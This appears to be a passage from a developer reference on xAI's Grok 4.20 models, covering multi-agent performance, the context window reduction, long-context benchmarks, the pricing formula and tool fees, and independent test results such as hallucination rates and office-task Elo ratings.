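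The best recent evidence in favour of teams comes from long technical jobs that a program can score automatically, such as speeding up code or completing a formal proof. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the best result from 100 agents working alone with the best from ten teams of ten, whose members shared notes on a forum. The agents worked on 12 such jobs for 12 hours each. The teams' best result was better on 10 of the 12 jobs, and better by an average of 27 per cent across all 12. Sharing notes helped even within a single team. On one job, a team of ten averaged 79.0 points, while the expected best score from ten separate agents was 69.1. Both sides had the same number of agents and hours, but may not have used the same number of tokens.

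Much of the gain came from running several teams and keeping the best result. If the scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of *N* attempts will be about μ + σ√(2 ln *N*) when *N* is large. Teamwork raises μ, and repetition adds the second term. One big team is a single attempt, so it doesn't benefit from the second term. Teams of 100 also did worse than teams of 64 on all four jobs where the researchers tried both.

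A Grok request is also a single attempt, whether it uses 4 agents or 16. If a task has an automatic check, such as a set of tests that code must pass, a developer could send several 4-agent requests and keep the best answer. This may well work better than one 16-agent request. A research report has no such check, so the developer has to rely on the leader agent's judgement.

Wang and colleagues also found that their teams performed worse when a manager assigned the work. This would be a reason to doubt Grok's design if its leader agent assigns tasks, but not if the leader only writes up the discussion. xAI's guide is consistent with either role.

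### Tests of the multi-agent model itself

Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models and vote for the better one, ranked the multi-agent model separately. It placed 7th for search, 11th for text and 22nd for questions about images, as Aigazine reported. It did better in some specialist categories, including 3rd for medicine and healthcare and 6th for mathematics. The search ranking fits what xAI built the model for. But voters choose the answer they prefer, which isn't always the more accurate one, and the rankings don't account for how many tokens each model used.

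Verdent also cites a 78 per cent non-hallucination rate, measured by Artificial Analysis, in the agents' favour. That rate probably belongs to the reasoning model, a single model with no sub-agents to check its work, because The Decoder reported it together with that model's Intelligence Index score.

No published test seems to compare the multi-agent and reasoning models on the same tasks with equal numbers of tokens, or 4 agents with 16. A developer could run a rough comparison with a few dozen questions like those the product's users will ask. The `usage` field in each response gives the number of tokens, so the developer could check whether asking the reasoning model several times, for the same money, works just as well.

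## The two-million-token context window

At launch, Grok 4.20 accepted up to 2 million tokens in one request, or about 3,000 pages. xAI's documentation now gives the limit as 1 million tokens. The only published scores for how well the model reads long documents seem to come from prompts of about 100,000 tokens, a twentieth of the original limit.

### What a developer can do with it

The usual way to ask a model about a large set of documents is retrieval, in which a program splits the documents into passages, searches for those that seem to match the question, and sends only those to the model. xAI's built-in document search, Collections Search, is meant for this. With a large enough context window, the developer can skip the search and send all the documents.

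The table shows roughly what fits in the context window. The bank's figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which describes a customer-support test built on the bank's policies. The company reports and the mixed collection come from AA-LCR, a test of long-document reasoning that Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced that August. Artificial Analysis counted the AA-LCR tokens with an OpenAI tokenizer, so Grok's counts may differ somewhat.

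| Material | Tokens | Fits in 2 million | Fits in 1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 700 policy documents from a bank | 195,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 80,000 lines of code, at 10 tokens a line (assumed) | 800,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 92 company reports | 1.48 million | Yes | No |
| 234 reports, legal documents and other papers | 2.98 million | No | No |

Sending all the material to the model helps most when a search is likely to miss something. If a company wants to know whether any of its supplier contracts contradict each other, no single passage will match the question, because a contradiction only shows up when two clauses are compared. Similarly, a fault in one code file may depend on a function in another file that never mentions the first, so a search for the error message would find only part of the explanation.

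If the answer is in one place, retrieval is usually better. The model processes a few pages instead of thousands, which is faster and cheaper, and xAI charges a higher rate once a prompt reaches 200,000 tokens. A developer can also combine the two methods by using a loose search to discard clearly irrelevant documents and sending the rest whole.

Rate limits can also restrict very long prompts. Google Cloud lists a context length of 2 million tokens for the reasoning and non-reasoning models but sets a quota of 540,000 input tokens per minute. One full prompt would use almost four minutes of quota, and Google might refuse it. xAI allows 2.5 million tokens per minute for the multi-agent model, enough for two prompts of the current maximum length.

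### Accepting a long prompt and using it well

The context window determines only how much text a model accepts. A model can accept 3,000 pages and still overlook the one that matters, or find every relevant page and combine them wrongly.

The simplest test of long prompts is the "needle in a haystack", in which the tester hides a sentence in a long text and asks the model to find it. The model can often pass by matching words in the question to words in the sentence. Real work tends to be harder. To compare profit margins across twelve annual reports, a model has to find the right figures in each, account for differences in how the companies define profit, and do the arithmetic. Artificial Analysis found that simple retrieval tests greatly overestimate how well models handle long material in practice.

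xAI itself sells a way to make prompts shorter. In May 2026 it released Context Compaction, which condenses a long conversation before the next request. SpaceXSI's release notes promise lower cost, a faster start and "sharper responses on long agent loops". The last of these would be an odd benefit to advertise if models used long prompts as well as short ones.

### How Grok 4.20 did on AA-LCR

AA-LCR (Artificial Analysis Long Context Reasoning) has 100 questions about 30 sets of documents. The sets average about 100,000 tokens, or 150 pages. For each question, the model gets the whole set of documents in its prompt and has to draw on several of them to infer an answer that none of them states directly, for example by comparing financial results across company reports or tracking a party through a series of legal documents. Almost two thirds of the questions concern company documents.

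The questions are also hard for people. Artificial Analysis gave testers the same documents, and they typically answered 40 to 60 per cent of them correctly on the first attempt. It kept only questions that at least one tester had answered correctly.

| Model | AA-LCR score |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI o3, the leader in August 2025 | 69% |
| Grok 4 | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 with reasoning | 59% |
| Grok 4.20 without reasoning | 18% |
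| Exaone 4.0 32B, the lowest in August 2025 | 14% |

The Grok 4.20 scores come second-hand from Design for Online, like those in the earlier comparison. The site has a separate entry for "xAI: Grok 4.20" with a score of 17.3 per cent. The other scores in that entry match the April revision without reasoning, so the very low result probably wasn't due to one unusual run.

One likely reason for the 41-point gap between the two Grok 4.20 models is that these questions need intermediate results, such as a figure from each report, which the reasoning model can write down before it answers. But when the test came out, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a non-reasoning model with a 1-million-token window, beat some well-known reasoning models. The weakness therefore seems particular to Grok 4.20's non-reasoning model, which makes that model a poor choice for questions that span several long documents.

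The reasoning model's score is respectable next to the human testers' scores, but it is nine points below that of Grok 4, whose window was about an eighth of the size. With only 100 questions, chance can easily move a score by several points, so the gap is weak evidence that the newer model is worse at reading, and the result is no evidence that the larger window helped.

Grok 4.20's true score may be a little higher than 59 per cent, because the old version of the test could have marked some correct answers wrong. Artificial Analysis later corrected 16 of the 100 official answers, changed the instructions and switched to a different grading model. Artificial Analysis' *AA-LCR v1.1* gives the current top score as 88.7 per cent, for Kimi K3, but scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable, so that figure overstates how much models have improved since the spring.

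### What happens to accuracy in longer prompts

AA-LCR tests inputs only up to about 100,000 tokens, while Grok 4.20's limit was originally two million and is now one million. Tests of other models suggest that accuracy would drop somewhere between that length and the limit, but their results differ on how much.

The broadest of these tests goes up to 1 million tokens. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, tested 26 models at eight lengths, starting at 8,000 tokens and doubling each time. The tasks included finding items in a long text, answering questions, understanding code and learning a task from examples in the prompt. For each ability, they averaged the scores over the whole range of lengths:

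average = Σ (ℓᵢ₊₁ − ℓᵢ) × (sᵢ + sᵢ₊₁)/2 ÷ (ℓₙ − ℓ₀),

where sᵢ is the score at length ℓᵢ. This is the area under a graph of score against length, divided by the width of the graph. Because the lengths double, the last step, from about 500,000 to 1 million tokens, carries about half the weight.

They then combined these averages into an overall score. When they extended the range from 128,000 tokens to 1 million, the score fell by an average of 24.3 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 lost the least, at 8.5 per cent, and the non-reasoning version of GLM-4.7 lost the most, at 60.5 per cent. Part of the average loss may be due to smaller context windows, since the researchers cut text from the middle of any prompt too long for a model.

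Performance depended heavily on the type of task. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview fell from 85 to 50 on finding items in the text, but still scored 98 on learning from examples. Many models lost relatively little on code. If Grok 4.20 behaves similarly, a large code base would be a safer use of the window than a search through thousands of pages of prose. Huang and colleagues don't mention Grok 4.20 when they discuss how the rankings changed. Losses ranged from 8.5 to 60.5 per cent, so the average is a poor guide to any one model.

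Accuracy can also fall well before 1 million tokens. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and all of them did worse at the longer length. GLM 4.7 dropped from 86.4 to 83.2 per cent, while GLM 4.5 Air dropped from 92.5 to 72.0. Anyone choosing between the two from short-prompt results would have picked the less accurate model for long prompts. At the longer length, the models also invented answers more often about things that weren't in the documents. Grok 4.20 was almost certainly not included, because the study ran models on several kinds of hardware, which normally requires access to their weights, and xAI hasn't released Grok 4.20's.

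Long-context tasks can be difficult for reasons other than length. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) used prompts of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens and made the tasks harder in several ways. Several leading models did well on the easy versions, but performance fell sharply on the hard ones. Grok 4.20 wasn't among the models tested.

For Grok 4.20 with reasoning, then, 59 per cent is probably an optimistic estimate for AA-LCR's kind of question at several times the length. A developer can measure the effect fairly cheaply:

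1. Collect a few dozen questions with known answers, along with the documents needed to answer them.
2. Ask each question with only those documents in the prompt.
3. Add unrelated documents until the prompt reaches 200,000 tokens, and ask again.
4. Repeat at the longest length the product will need, with the relevant documents at the beginning, middle and end.

The questions and evidence stay the same, so a clear fall in accuracy must come from the added text or the evidence's position in it. If accuracy falls sharply, retrieval is worth the extra work even though everything would fit in the window.

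### The change from 2 million to 1 million

xAI cut the listed window at some point between the launch in March and 3 June 2026. The Decoder reported 2 million tokens at launch, and a copy of xAI's page for the non-reasoning model from 3 June already has 1 million. The current pages for the reasoning model and the multi-agent model have the same figure.

xAI doesn't appear to have announced the change or given a reason for it. The release notes for those months cover much smaller matters, such as expiry dates for uploaded files, but have no entry on the window. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), an outside log of changes to the documentation, has an entry for 13 July that includes "1M context". This isn't the date of the change, as the entry records xAI restoring tables that it had published before.

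Many other sites still list the old figure:

| Source | Window listed (tokens) | Price listed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | 1 million | $1.25/$2.50 |
| OpenRouter | 2 million | $1.25/$2.50 |
| Artificial Analysis | 2 million | $1.25/$2.50 |
| Vals AI | 2 million | $2/$6 |
| Google Cloud | 2 million | – |
| Cloudflare (multi-agent model) | 2 million | – |

Vals AI still lists the launch price, so its entry is probably out of date. OpenRouter and Artificial Analysis have updated the price but not the context window, so their pages look more current than they are.

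xAI's own figure is the safest one to plan around for requests that end up at xAI, including those sent through Cloudflare. Cloudflare's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent* labels the model "Proxied", meaning that Cloudflare passes requests on, so it can't offer a larger window than xAI accepts. Google Cloud might be different because it sets its own limits and quotas for the model. xAI's servers may still accept more than 1 million tokens. A single oversized request would show whether they do, although xAI could start enforcing the limit later.

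The model names, even the dated ones, stayed the same when the documented limit halved, so developers couldn't tell from the name that it had changed. A program that sent all 92 company reports from AA-LCR at once would be within the old limit but almost 500,000 tokens over the new one. Its developer would have to split the reports into two batches or go back to retrieval. Switching to xAI's latest model, Grok 4.7, wouldn't help because its window is only 500,000 tokens.

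## How a request is priced

xAI charges for the tokens in a request, with a separate rate for each type of token, and for each use of its built-in tools. The three variants have had the same rates as each other since the launch. The multi-agent model still costs several times as much per question, because it uses more tokens and makes more tool calls.

### The rates and the formula

At launch, xAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for every request. A third, much lower rate covers cached input, which is prompt text that xAI's servers have already processed for an earlier request.

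| Price per million tokens | Launch | Launch, long prompt | Now | Now, long prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input | $2.00 | $4.00 | $1.25 | $2.50 |
| Cached input | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Output, including reasoning | $6.00 | $12.00 | $2.50 | $5.00 |

xAI's *Pricing* gives the current rates and counts a prompt as long if it has 200,000 tokens or more. The launch rates come from *Grok 4.20 Beta Reasoning (0309)*, a listing by LLM Gateway, a company that passes requests on to xAI.

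xAI's price list has identical rates for all three variants, and OpenRouter's March listing had the multi-agent model at $2/$6. Some blog posts put that model at $10/$50, which contradicts both sources.

The cost of a request in dollars is

cost = *k* × [*p*ᵢ(*I* − *C*) + *p*꜀*C* + *p*ₒ(*A* + *R*)] ÷ 1,000,000 + *T*,

where *I* is the number of input tokens, *C* is how many of those were cached, *A* is the length of the answer and *R* is the number of reasoning tokens. The three *p*s are the ordinary rates for input, cached input and output. *T* is the charge for built-in tools. For most requests *k* is 1, but it rises to 2 for a long prompt and falls to 0.8 for work sent in a batch.

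The 15-page contract from the start of this reference has 10,000 input tokens and a 1,000-token summary. Its cost has changed as follows:

| Request | At launch | Now | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary without reasoning | 2.6 cents | 1.5 cents | −42% |
| Summary with 3,000 reasoning tokens | 4.4 cents | 2.25 cents | −49% |
| The same, with the contract already cached | 2.6 cents | 1.2 cents | −54% |

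Caching saves about a cent in the last row, so it matters most to a program that sends many questions about the same text. It seems to be automatic. Cloudflare's published example requests contain no instruction to cache, but xAI applied the cached rate to part of every prompt for which the token counts are available.

Reasoning tokens can account for most of a request's cost. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Return inference cost in cost_in_usd_ticks*, reproduces the usage data for an xAI request with a 4-token answer. The model used 594 reasoning tokens, which made up 96 per cent of the 0.15-cent cost. That cost matches the current rates for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.3, so the model was probably one of those.

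### The price cut

xAI cut the price of Grok 4.20 on about 30 April or 1 May 2026, as it released Grok 4.3. The input rate fell by 37.5 per cent and the output rate by 58.3 per cent, while the cached rate stayed at $0.20.

xAI doesn't appear to have announced a date. SpaceXSI's release notes mention neither the cut nor Grok 4.3. But on 30 April, Artificial Analysis' *xAI has launched Grok 4.3* (2026) described the new model's input and output prices as 37.5 and 58.3 per cent below those of Grok 4.20. Grok 4.3 costs $1.25/$2.50, so Artificial Analysis must have been comparing it with Grok 4.20 at $2/$6. By late on 1 May (UTC), xAI was charging the lower rates for Grok 4.20 too. An example response in Cloudflare's documentation has a timestamp from that evening, and its cost works out exactly at $1.25/$2.50.

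This dating assumes that Artificial Analysis used that day's price for Grok 4.20. If it used an older price, the cut could have come slightly earlier.

The same Cloudflare page still lists $2/$6, so developers who buy through a reseller may not get xAI's price cut.

### Prompts of 200,000 tokens or more

Once a prompt reaches 200,000 tokens, xAI doubles the rate for every token in the request, including the output. This differs from an income tax band, where only the part above the threshold is charged at the higher rate. The jump in cost is large, as two requests with 2,000 output tokens each show:

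| Prompt | Input cost | Output cost | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 199,000 tokens | 24.9 cents | 0.5 cents | 25.4 cents |
| 201,000 tokens | 50.3 cents | 1.0 cents | 51.3 cents |

The extra 2,000 tokens, about three pages, add 26 cents. A program that often sends prompts just over the threshold can save money by trimming them. Splitting a longer prompt can also save money, although the model then can't compare one half with the other. A 300,000-token prompt with a 2,000-token answer costs 76 cents, while two 150,000-token prompts, each with a 2,000-token answer, cost 38.5 cents together.

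Caching makes later questions about the same long material much cheaper. For a code base of 800,000 tokens, the input for the first question costs $2.00. If xAI's servers still have all of it cached for the second question, the input costs 32 cents plus the cost of the new question.

The rule almost certainly applied under the launch prices as well. LLM Gateway, a reseller, lists the doubled rates next to $2/$6, under the model's launch identifier. The page gives no date for the prices, so it isn't proof that the rule applied on the first day. If it did, the $2/$6 price covered only prompts up to a tenth of the 2-million-token window that xAI offered at launch, and filling that window would have cost $8 in input alone.

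### Tools, batches and other charges

Each use of a built-in tool adds a fee to the charge for the tokens that the model reads and writes while using it. The model decides how many calls to make, so the developer doesn't know the total fee in advance.

ChangeRadar's *xAI · Grok*, an outside record of xAI's prices, preserves the tool charges from a version of the price list that xAI last updated on 27 May. Two of them have changed since:

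| Tool | Late May 2026 | Now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Web search | $5 per 1,000 calls | $5 per 1,000 calls |
| Code execution | $5 per 1,000 calls | $5 per 1,000 calls |
| Search of the developer's document collections | $2.50 per 1,000 calls | $2.50 per 1,000 calls |
| Search of files attached to a message | $10 per 1,000 calls | $5 per 1,000 calls |
| X search | $5 per 1,000 calls | $5 per 1,000 posts, $10 per 1,000 profiles |
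| Remote MCP tools | Tokens only | Tokens only |

The change to X search can raise its price a lot. xAI used to charge half a cent per search, however many posts it returned. It now charges half a cent for each post, including any parent or quoted posts that come with it, so a search that fetches 20 posts costs 10 cents. The new rule was in place by 10 October, the date on a later copy of xAI's price list.

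Functions that run in the developer's own program aren't on the list of tool charges. Their results still go back to the model as input, so a function that returns a long document costs more than one that returns a single number.

Developers who can wait can send requests in a batch, which takes 20 per cent off the price of every type of Grok 4.20 token but doesn't seem to reduce tool fees. According to xAI's *Batch API*, most batches finish within 24 hours, though xAI doesn't guarantee it.

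The batch discount used to be larger. CloudPrice's price-tracker entry, *xai grok 4 20 reasoning*, lists xAI's batch rates as $1 for input and $3 for output, half the standard rates of $2 and $6. Batch rates are now $1 and $2. If CloudPrice is right, batch users pay the same for input as they did before the price cut, and their rate for cached input has risen from $0.10 to $0.16.

The earlier example of sorting 100,000 support tickets shows how little some of them have gained:

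| 100,000 tickets | Launch, standard | Launch, batch | Now, standard | Now, batch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without reasoning | $86 | $43 | $52.50 | $42 |
| With reasoning | $266 | $133 | $127.50 | $102 |

The batch now costs one dollar less without reasoning. With reasoning, it costs 23 per cent less, because output makes up more of the cost.

A few other charges apply only to some developers:

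- **Priority processing**, which xAI introduced in June, doubles the token rates in return for a faster response. xAI charges the higher rate only if the response confirms that the request got priority.
- **Storage** costs $0.10 per gibibyte per day for document collections, or about $3 a month for each gibibyte, and a quarter of that for ordinary files.
- **Rule violations** cost 5 cents if xAI blocks a request to the Responses API before the model generates anything. If the model has already generated a reply, xAI charges for the tokens as usual.

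The five-cent charge for a blocked request is more than many ordinary requests cost. An app that passes on user input unchecked could run up a noticeable bill from these charges, so it may be worth filtering the input first.

### Why the multi-agent model costs more

xAI bills for the input, output and reasoning tokens of the leader agent and all the sub-agents, and for every built-in tool call that any of them makes. The same text can also appear on the bill more than once. If four agents read the question and the leader agent then reads what the others wrote, each reading counts as input.

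The reseller APIYI measured the effect in July 2026. It sent a prompt of about 40 tokens and was billed for 39,263 input tokens and 9,997 output tokens. With about 26,800 of the input tokens cached, the request cost about 4.6 cents at July's rates. At launch rates and without caching, it would have cost about 14 cents. This is weak evidence of what a typical question costs, because APIYI ran only one test and doesn't give the prompt.

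Cloudflare's documentation has better data because it includes the full responses to its example requests, with token counts and xAI's cost figure. The requests below date from 1 and 2 May. The first used the reasoning model and the other five the multi-agent model.

| Request | Input tokens (cached) | Output tokens | Searches | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Laws of thermodynamics, reasoning model | 132 (64) | 793 | 0 | 0.21 cents |
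| Laws of thermodynamics | 11,014 (8,448) | 3,159 | 0 | 1.28 cents |
| Why the moon looks larger near the horizon | 3,682 (3,264) | 2,319 | 0 | 0.70 cents |
| When two trains meet | 12,473 (9,600) | 2,560 | 0 | 1.19 cents |
| Three dishes to eat in Tokyo | 16,886 (11,648) | 6,443 | 0 | 2.50 cents |
| The week's news about xAI | 98,165 (43,072) | 8,087 | 21 | 20.27 cents |

The formula above reproduces all six costs exactly at the current rates.

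The first two rows are the only direct comparison. For the same question, the multi-agent model cost six times as much as the reasoning model. It used 83 times as many input tokens, though most of them were cached, and seven times as many reasoning tokens. The two answers were about the same length and covered the same laws, so the developer got little or nothing for the extra cent. APIYI warns that a multi-agent request can cost "tens of times more" than one to a regular model, which may be true of harder questions but wasn't true of this easy one.

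APIYI estimates that even the shortest request uses about 3,900 input tokens before the agents do any real work. The moon question used close to that, 3,682 in total. These tokens are presumably the agents' standing instructions, which are the same each time, so xAI can cache most of them.

Web search adds much more to the bill than the agents' discussion does. The news question cost eight times as much as the most expensive question without a search. Its 21 searches made up 52 per cent of the cost, input 38 per cent and output 10 per cent. The response lists only five of the searches because xAI returns only the leader agent's calls, so the sub-agents presumably made the other 16. The same request would have cost about 27 cents at launch rates. The price cut lowered that by only a quarter because it didn't apply to search fees.

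All five requests seem to have used 4 agents. The responses show an effort setting of "medium", which selects 4 agents, even when the request didn't specify a setting. So 4 is probably the default, at least through Cloudflare. There don't seem to be any published bills for requests with 16 agents. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of agents, the news question would cost about 80 cents with 16. It could cost less if agents that share findings need fewer searches each.

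Long documents could be especially expensive. If four agents each read a 100,000-token report, the 400,000 input tokens would cost 50 cents without caching, compared with 12.5 cents for one agent. It's unclear whether xAI applies the 200,000-token threshold to the developer's prompt or to the total for all the agents, because its page for the model refers only to requests "whose prompt reaches 200k tokens". If the total counts, the four agents' input would cost $1. None of the published bills is large enough to settle this.

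### Tracking the cost

Since April 2026, xAI has returned the cost of each request with the answer, in the `cost_in_usd_ticks` field of the `usage` data. According to xAI's *Cost Tracking*, one dollar is 10 billion ticks, so the 127,946,000 ticks for the multi-agent thermodynamics question are 1.28 cents. The figure accounts for tool fees and discounts, so developers don't have to calculate the cost from the token counts.

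The field has a few limitations:

- It covers one request, so the developer has to add up the turns of a conversation.
- A program that streams answers through OpenAI's library has to set `include_usage` to true, and gets the figure only at the end.
- Vercel's library doesn't pass the field on.
- Someone who buys through a reseller may see what xAI charged for the request, which can differ from the reseller's own price.

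The token counts still help explain why a request was expensive, but the two request formats count reasoning tokens differently. `output_tokens` in the Responses API already includes them, unlike `completion_tokens` in the Chat Completions format. For the multi-agent thermodynamics question, `output_tokens` was 3,159, of which 2,704 were reasoning tokens. The remaining 455 roughly match the length of the visible answer, so the reasoning count apparently includes what the sub-agents wrote.

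The number of reasoning tokens billed can't be worked out from the visible text. Cloudflare's response from the reasoning model contains some readable reasoning, which xAI's guide doesn't lead one to expect, but it is only three sentences long, and the bill was for 382 reasoning tokens.

xAI points developers to a field called `server_side_tool_usage` for tool calls. A similar field in Cloudflare's examples breaks the calls down by tool and includes those made by sub-agents. Only this field shows that the news question needed 21 searches rather than the five in the response.

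All these figures arrive after xAI has done the work, so a developer can't use them to stop an expensive request. The `max_output_tokens` setting limits output, but output was only a tenth of the cost of the news question. APIYI warns that a low limit can cut off the final answer, which suggests that the agents' hidden work counts towards the limit. The developer would then pay for most of the research and get an incomplete answer. The news request set `max_turns` to 4, which evidently didn't limit the agents to four searches. Leaving web search off when a question doesn't need it is a more dependable way to save money.

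## What independent tests found

In March 2026 Grok 4.20 was well behind the best models overall, but it guessed less than any of them when it didn't know an answer. With reasoning on, it scored 48 on the Intelligence Index, which combined ten tests at the time. That was six points above Grok 4 and nine below the leaders. Kuzevska, a co-founder of Revenue Experts AI, quotes a launch post in which Artificial Analysis ranked Grok 4.20 first on IFBench, a test of instruction following, and on avoiding false answers.

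Artificial Analysis had tested the reasoning and non-reasoning models by then but not the multi-agent model, according to gu-log's *Grok 4.20 Beta*. The scores below are for the reasoning model.

### How AA-Omniscience counts answers

The record for avoiding false answers comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by Artificial Analysis. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent drew the questions from authoritative sources and rewrote or removed any that were ambiguous. The model has no documents or web search. Its instructions are to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

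One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. A second language model gives each answer one of four grades:

| Grade | Example | Number of answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 24.8 | *c* |
| Partially correct | 25 | *p* |
| Incorrect | 28.0 | *i* |
| Not attempted | The model isn't certain without checking a source | *a* |

Three measures follow from these counts:

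accuracy = *c* ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

hallucination rate = *i* ÷ (*p* + *i* + *a*)

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

The non-hallucination rate is 100 per cent minus the hallucination rate, which depends only on what a model does with the questions it fails to get right. The index runs from −100 to 100, and a model scores above zero only if it gives more right answers than wrong ones. Only three of the first 36 models did, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth with a score of zero.

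### What the 78 per cent record means

If a model gets 30 of 100 questions right and has a non-hallucination rate of 78 per cent, it gives wrong answers to about 15 of the other 70 and declines about 55, assuming none are partially correct. Its index score is 30 − 15 = 15. About two thirds of its 45 answers are right, so anyone who takes 78 per cent as the chance that an answer is correct will trust the model too much.

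The figure is also unrelated to xAI's 4.2 per cent for Grok 4.1, which came from a different kind of test.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. The previous record holder, Claude Haiku 4.5, hallucinated on about 25 per cent of the questions it didn't answer correctly, but its accuracy in the test by Jackson and colleagues was only 16 per cent. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page with a hallucination rate of 1 per cent. It is a tiny model, with about a billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training).

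Grok 4.20's accuracy was fairly low. Grok 4.3 scored 35 per cent, which Artificial Analysis put eight points above the April revision of Grok 4.20, so that revision scored about 27 per cent. The next table turns the published rates into answers per 100 questions. It includes two later models, whose results come from Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026).

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partially correct | Hallucination rate |
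| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 39 | 22 | 64% |
| Grok 4.20, April revision | 27 | 12 | 61 | 17% |
| Grok 4.3 | 35 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Grok 4.5 | 52 | 26 | 22 | 54% |

The April revision gave 27 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than Grok 4, but also 12 fewer right ones. It may know less than Grok 4, or it may decline some questions it would have got right, and the published figures aren't enough to tell which. Its full answers were still more trustworthy, since more than two thirds of them were right, compared with about half of Grok 4's.

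Whether that is a good trade depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. In late April, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page had GPT-5.5 first for accuracy, at 57 per cent, with an index score of 20. That means about 37 wrong answers per 100 questions. The April revision's index score works out at about 15, so GPT-5.5 was ahead if one wrong answer cancels out one right answer, as the index assumes. Now let a wrong answer do *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good. The two models are level when

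57 − 37*k* = 27 − 12*k*,

which gives *k* = 1.2. Above that, Grok 4.20 is the better choice. A wrong drug dose or an invented court case surely does more harm than that, while a wrong answer in a trivia game probably doesn't.

A model that often declines to answer may be more useful with web search, because it can look up what it doesn't know. Jackson and colleagues suggest giving web search to models with low accuracy and low hallucination rates. AA-Omniscience doesn't test this, so a developer would have to check that Grok 4.20 searches when it is unsure.

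### What happened to the record

The April revision cut Grok 4.20's hallucination rate from 22 to 17 per cent. In late April, the two versions of Grok 4.20 had the two lowest rates. MiMo-V2.5-Pro was third at 25 per cent, the same rate as Grok 4.3. Grok 4.20 had lost the lead by September.

xAI's own later models gave up some of this caution in return for knowledge. Grok 4.3 gained eight points of accuracy over the April revision and lost eight on the non-hallucination rate. Grok 4.5 went much further, with 52 per cent accuracy and a 54 per cent hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis notes that larger models commonly know more but are also more confident, and Musk has said that Grok 4.5 is three times the size of its predecessor.

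The rate rose from 25 to 54 per cent because Grok 4.5 declined far fewer of the questions it couldn't answer. About two thirds of its full answers were still right, much the same as for Grok 4.3 and the April revision of Grok 4.20. A user would get more than twice as many wrong answers from it as from the April revision, and almost twice as many right ones.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a version of 3,000 questions. It took out questions that had become too easy, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing scores across the two versions. On 1 November the leaders in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* were:

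- Gemini 4 Argon for the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent.
- Claude Fable 5.1 for accuracy, at 68 per cent.
- Gemini 4 Carbon for the combined score, at 54.

Gemini 4 Carbon also had the second-lowest hallucination rate, at 11 per cent. Those two figures imply an accuracy of about 59 per cent. That is roughly twice the April revision's accuracy, with a lower hallucination rate, on a question set that is harder for most models. So reducing a model's hallucination rate doesn't have to reduce its accuracy, even if it did for xAI's models.

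### Office tasks

Grok 4.20 did much worse at producing finished office work. Artificial Analysis tests this with GDPval-AA, its version of an OpenAI test, which has 220 tasks from 44 occupations. The model has a command line and web access, and must hand in files. A language model then compares two models' files for the same task, without being told which model made which.

The results become Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If one model's rating is *d* points below another's, the share of comparisons it should win is

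1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d*/400)).

At launch, Grok 4.20 had a rating of about 1,062, roughly level with the much cheaper Grok 4.1 Fast, according to gu-log. The April revision was rated 1,179, Grok 4.3 was rated 1,500, and the leader, GPT-5.5, was rated 1,776. By the rating formula, the April revision would win about 14 per cent of comparisons with Grok 4.3 and 3 per cent with GPT-5.5.

This contrasts sharply with the 97 per cent that Grok 4.20 scored at launch on τ²-Bench Telecom. Both tests involve several steps and the use of tools, but in the telecom test the model works with a customer to solve a defined technical problem, while an office task may leave it to decide what a good spreadsheet or report should contain. The telecom score is therefore a poor guide for developers who want an agent for open-ended work.

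Artificial Analysis has since changed the scale twice, so these ratings don't line up with the ones it publishes now.

### The April revision

The April revision (0309 v2) improved most on the office tasks and on hallucination. It scored slightly lower on two tests where the launch version was already strong.

| Test | Launch version | April revision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence Index | 48 | 49 |
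| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 22% | 17% |
| GDPval-AA | 1,062 | 1,179 |
| IFBench | 82.9% | 81% |
| τ²-Bench Telecom | 96.5% | 93% |

The 117-point gain on GDPval-AA means the revision should beat the launch version in about two out of three comparisons. Part of the gain may not be real, because the launch rating was taken on the first day and such ratings change as more comparisons come in. The two small declines could easily be chance.

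Artificial Analysis now gives the revision a score of 26 on the Intelligence Index, slightly below the median of 28 for comparable models. Most or all of the fall from 49 must come from harder tests in newer versions of the index. Grok 4.3's score fell in the same way, from 53 in April to 38 in July. Artificial Analysis has also marked Grok 4.20 as deprecated, and measures its speed every 18 hours instead of every 6.

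### Vals AI's results

Vals AI is the other testing company with a broad set of results. In its report of 13 March, it judged the reasoning model generally better than xAI's earlier models but found weaknesses in some fields. The model's overall accuracy was 47.65 per cent.

Vals AI's page now has 17 separate results, each with a current rank:

| Position among the models tested | Number of results | Scores |
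| --- | --- | --- |
| Top 35 per cent | 5 | 74% to 89% |
| Middle | 2 | 72% and 78% |
| Bottom fifth | 10 | 0.3% to 63% |

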